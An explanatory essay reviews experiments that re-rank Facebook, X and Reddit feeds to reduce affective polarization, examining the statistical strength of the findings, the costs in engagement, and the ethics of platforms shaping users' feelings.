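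The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked every political post for the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut the number those participants saw by 91%. In another group's feeds, they inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised the number seen by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

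The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. They asked on the day after the experiment and also during it, through short questions placed among the posts. The table gives the difference from the control group, in points out of 100:

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
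| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All eight differences were statistically significant. The two treatments pushed feelings in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the posts caused the change. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so probably few of them were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects were about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

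The size of the effect is less certain. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval for warmth afterwards runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. They don't know how long the change lasted, because their final survey was a day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by then. They recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and who used X in a desktop browser.

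Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment may have been too small to detect one. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Those rates are 38% and 16% lower, but the differences could be due to chance. The researchers concede that a larger study might find a difference, though they expect any effect to be small.

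### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran for longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The study tested the three winners alongside two rankers that the organisers had chosen, partly with funding from Google's Jigsaw. A browser extension applied these five rankers to people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants were American adults, with roughly 1,400 assigned to each ranker and twice as many to a control group.

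*Uprank Bridging* used classifiers from Jigsaw's Perspective service to score each post or comment for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It put those with the highest average first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracted two kinds of bad quality from the same average:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Manipulation here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and appeals to outrage or alienation, and toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. If a well-argued but insulting post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.6 for manipulation and 0.4 for toxicity, and a milder post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on the same measures, the first ranker would put the insulting post on top. The second would rank the milder post higher, scoring it 0.35 and the insulting post 0.1.

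*Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others expected to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. A language model estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable and interesting an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and a post qualified if both estimates were at least 3. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates. Community Notes, by contrast, infers agreement between opposing sides from people's ratings.

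*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against what people expect of a party, such as a well-known liberal voicing doubts about immigration. It also used posts the reader would probably disagree with from sources they usually agree with, and the reverse. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed, without removing anything. The stories matched the topics the reader usually saw.

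The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations (SD), and time is in minutes per day. Negative numbers mean less polarization, worse experience and less time. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
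| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The experience index is based on whether people said that, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world.

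Across all five rankers, well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. Trust in other people, a secondary measure, rose slightly. Even *Add News* did not improve news knowledge. Among participants who were not Democrats, news knowledge fell by 0.147 SD across the rankers, while among Democrats it did not change significantly. With so many subgroups and outcomes, a few such differences will appear by chance, but a platform that adopted one of these rankers would have good reason to check whether this one is real.

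The worse experience came mainly from *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News*. Both show people material they did not choose to follow, and *Challenging Stereotypes* also removes posts they may have wanted. The organisers' summary, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that they did not refine the rankers through user testing before the experiment, as a product team would. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* did without significantly worsening experience, so it looks like the best compromise of the five. However, it depends on Perspective, which Jigsaw is closing.

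### How firm the polarization result is

Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three of them (polarization, experience and time spent). A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one looks significant. The paper reports no correction for testing multiple outcomes.

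The standard error of the polarization result is 0.012, which implies a p-value of about 0.02. The strictest common correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which lowers it to 0.5%. The polarization result would not meet that threshold, but the finding that the rankers worsened people's experience would, with a p-value of about 0.002. By this standard, the evidence that the rankers made feeds slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarized.

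That reading is somewhat harsh. Most of the rankers were designed to reduce polarization, so it was not just one of ten outcomes, and the researchers had said in advance that they would pool the five rankers. All five estimates also point the same way, although they share a control group and so give weaker support than five separate experiments would. The earlier result from X also makes a real effect more plausible.

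Stray and colleagues also report the effect in degrees. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5, from an average of about 40. They equate this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization. The gap would still be over 38 degrees, so the comparison in years makes the change sound larger than it is. On its own, the 1.5-degree fall is significant only at the 10% level.

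The paper compares this figure with the 2.1 degrees reported by Piccardi and colleagues, who asked only about the other party. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge figure also reflects feelings towards people's own party. Participants grew slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount, and neither change was significant by itself. Some of the reduction in polarization may therefore be a loss of enthusiasm for one's own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

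Recruitment was another weak point. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the researchers had planned for up to 12,000. The participants were also unusual in being willing to let strangers record their feeds for months, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

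Dropouts probably did not distort the comparison between the groups. Re-ranking began at least 14 days after a person signed up, so it could not have caused anyone to leave in the first week. People given a new ranking also answered later surveys about as often as the control group.

The treatment was shorter than the "six months" in the paper's abstract suggests. By the last survey, in January, the two bridging rankers had been running for about four months and the other three for about three months, or slightly less on Facebook. The survey results also include answers from the week before the election, when those three had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks.

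Participants also had little exposure to the re-ranked feeds. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where they spent around ten minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and they still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. The organisers argue that effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing posts, and authors would change what they write to suit it. These steps are reasonable, but the experiment did not measure them. Authors could also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers score highly, as the Polish parties adapted to Facebook's weights.

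The effect also seems to depend on X. Among participants who had not used X before re-ranking began, polarization fell by 0.015 SD, about half as much as in the full sample, and the change was not statistically significant. That group was smaller, so this could be due to chance. It is unclear whether the rankers would have much effect on a less political platform.

### What the values cost in engagement

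Stray and colleagues conclude that improving some social outcomes does not necessarily conflict with a business built on engagement. The word "necessarily" matters because time spent fell on two of the three platforms. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Relative to those averages, the reported changes are about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Total time across the three platforms fell by roughly 2%, which is significant only at the 10% level.

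A 7% drop in users' time would be an enormous loss for Facebook. By comparison, Meta's ranking by users' intention to return raised sessions by only 0.03%. A team would probably never get to launch a change that cut users' time by 7%, even if the loss on phones turned out to be smaller.

The increase on X is the best evidence for the optimistic view. Outsiders with no access to X's data on its users made a ranking that raised time on X, so X's own ranking was not already getting as much time as possible. A company in that position could promote social values and increase time spent. The organisers say they don't know why X differed from the other two platforms. Not every well-meant ranking would have this effect, since *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by about 17%.

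The pooled figures for time are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they match the figures for the two bridging rankers alone almost to the last digit. A plain average of the five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The paper does not explain the match. Its statistical model may be the cause. The model compares people who started on the same dates and gives most of the control group the bridging rankers' start date, so the later rankers may have had almost no influence on the result. If so, the reported increase on X describes only the two bridging rankers, and the average increase across all five is less than half as large.

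Another experiment found a clearer drop in use. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, people spent about 9% less time on Facebook. Stray and colleagues cite this work as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. Hiding posts is a stronger measure than moving them down, since it also leaves people with less to read. Still, the result is close to the 7% drop with the rankers on Facebook, which makes a drop there hard to dismiss as an accident of one study.

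The effect on engagement therefore seems to depend on the platform and on how a designer pursues the value. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced time spent on Facebook but increased it on X. The small experiment on X could not have detected a moderate drop in engagement, so it shouldn't count as a second case where re-ranking by values didn't reduce engagement. None of these studies could measure how long-term retention would change if every user had the new feed.

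More time on X isn't clearly good for users either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can also spend longer on a feed because it is harder to leave. People given the new rankings spent more time on X but reported slightly worse experiences across the three platforms. The experience index combines the platforms, so the two results may concern different people, but they give no reason to think the extra time reflects satisfaction.

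### Who decides what people should feel

In each of these experiments on political feeds, the researchers decided that people ought to feel warmer towards the other party and changed what they read to achieve this. Participants agreed to have their feeds altered, but were told little about the purpose so that knowing it would not affect their answers. A platform would probably not ask its users at all. If a company can make people warmer towards their opponents without their noticing, it can use the same method to make them colder, as Piccardi and colleagues demonstrated in half of their design.

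Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already encode values, usually implicit ones such as engagement and time spent. Writing a value down as an instruction to a language model at least makes it visible and adjustable. Leaving the ranking alone is therefore not neutral, but that doesn't justify any particular replacement, including theirs.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that changing people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they aim to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to remove conflict or force agreement. They take this idea from peacemaking. They used existing measures of polarization and empathy instead of inventing their own. They also kept political disagreement in the feed. *Challenging Stereotypes*, for instance, alternated between liberal and conservative posts.

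That answer is more convincing for rankers that target threats and insults, which few people would defend as a contribution to debate. In the experiment on X, though, one of the eight attitudes that counted against a post was opposition to cooperation between the parties, which is a legitimate political position. The rule that a post must show at least four of these attitudes protects most posts that merely argue against a compromise, but an angry post about a real abuse of power could still meet it. Facebook's staff had raised a similar worry about angry reactions.

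The goal of warmer feelings is also open to dispute, because such feelings are only a proxy for a healthier democracy. Stray and colleagues note that some scholars find little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic acts or violence. Their results fit that doubt, since polarization fell slightly but support for violence did not. If the connection is weak, a platform could raise feeling thermometer scores for years without making undemocratic acts or violence less likely.

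Letting users set the weights avoids having a company choose for everyone. But it gives up aims that depend on what other people see, and it can leave each person with a feed that repeats their own outlook. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value's weight relative to the rest of the population, so that nobody can turn off a competing value completely. They also worry that a platform or government could use their method to force values on people. Whoever set the limits would be overruling the users who most wanted to exceed them.
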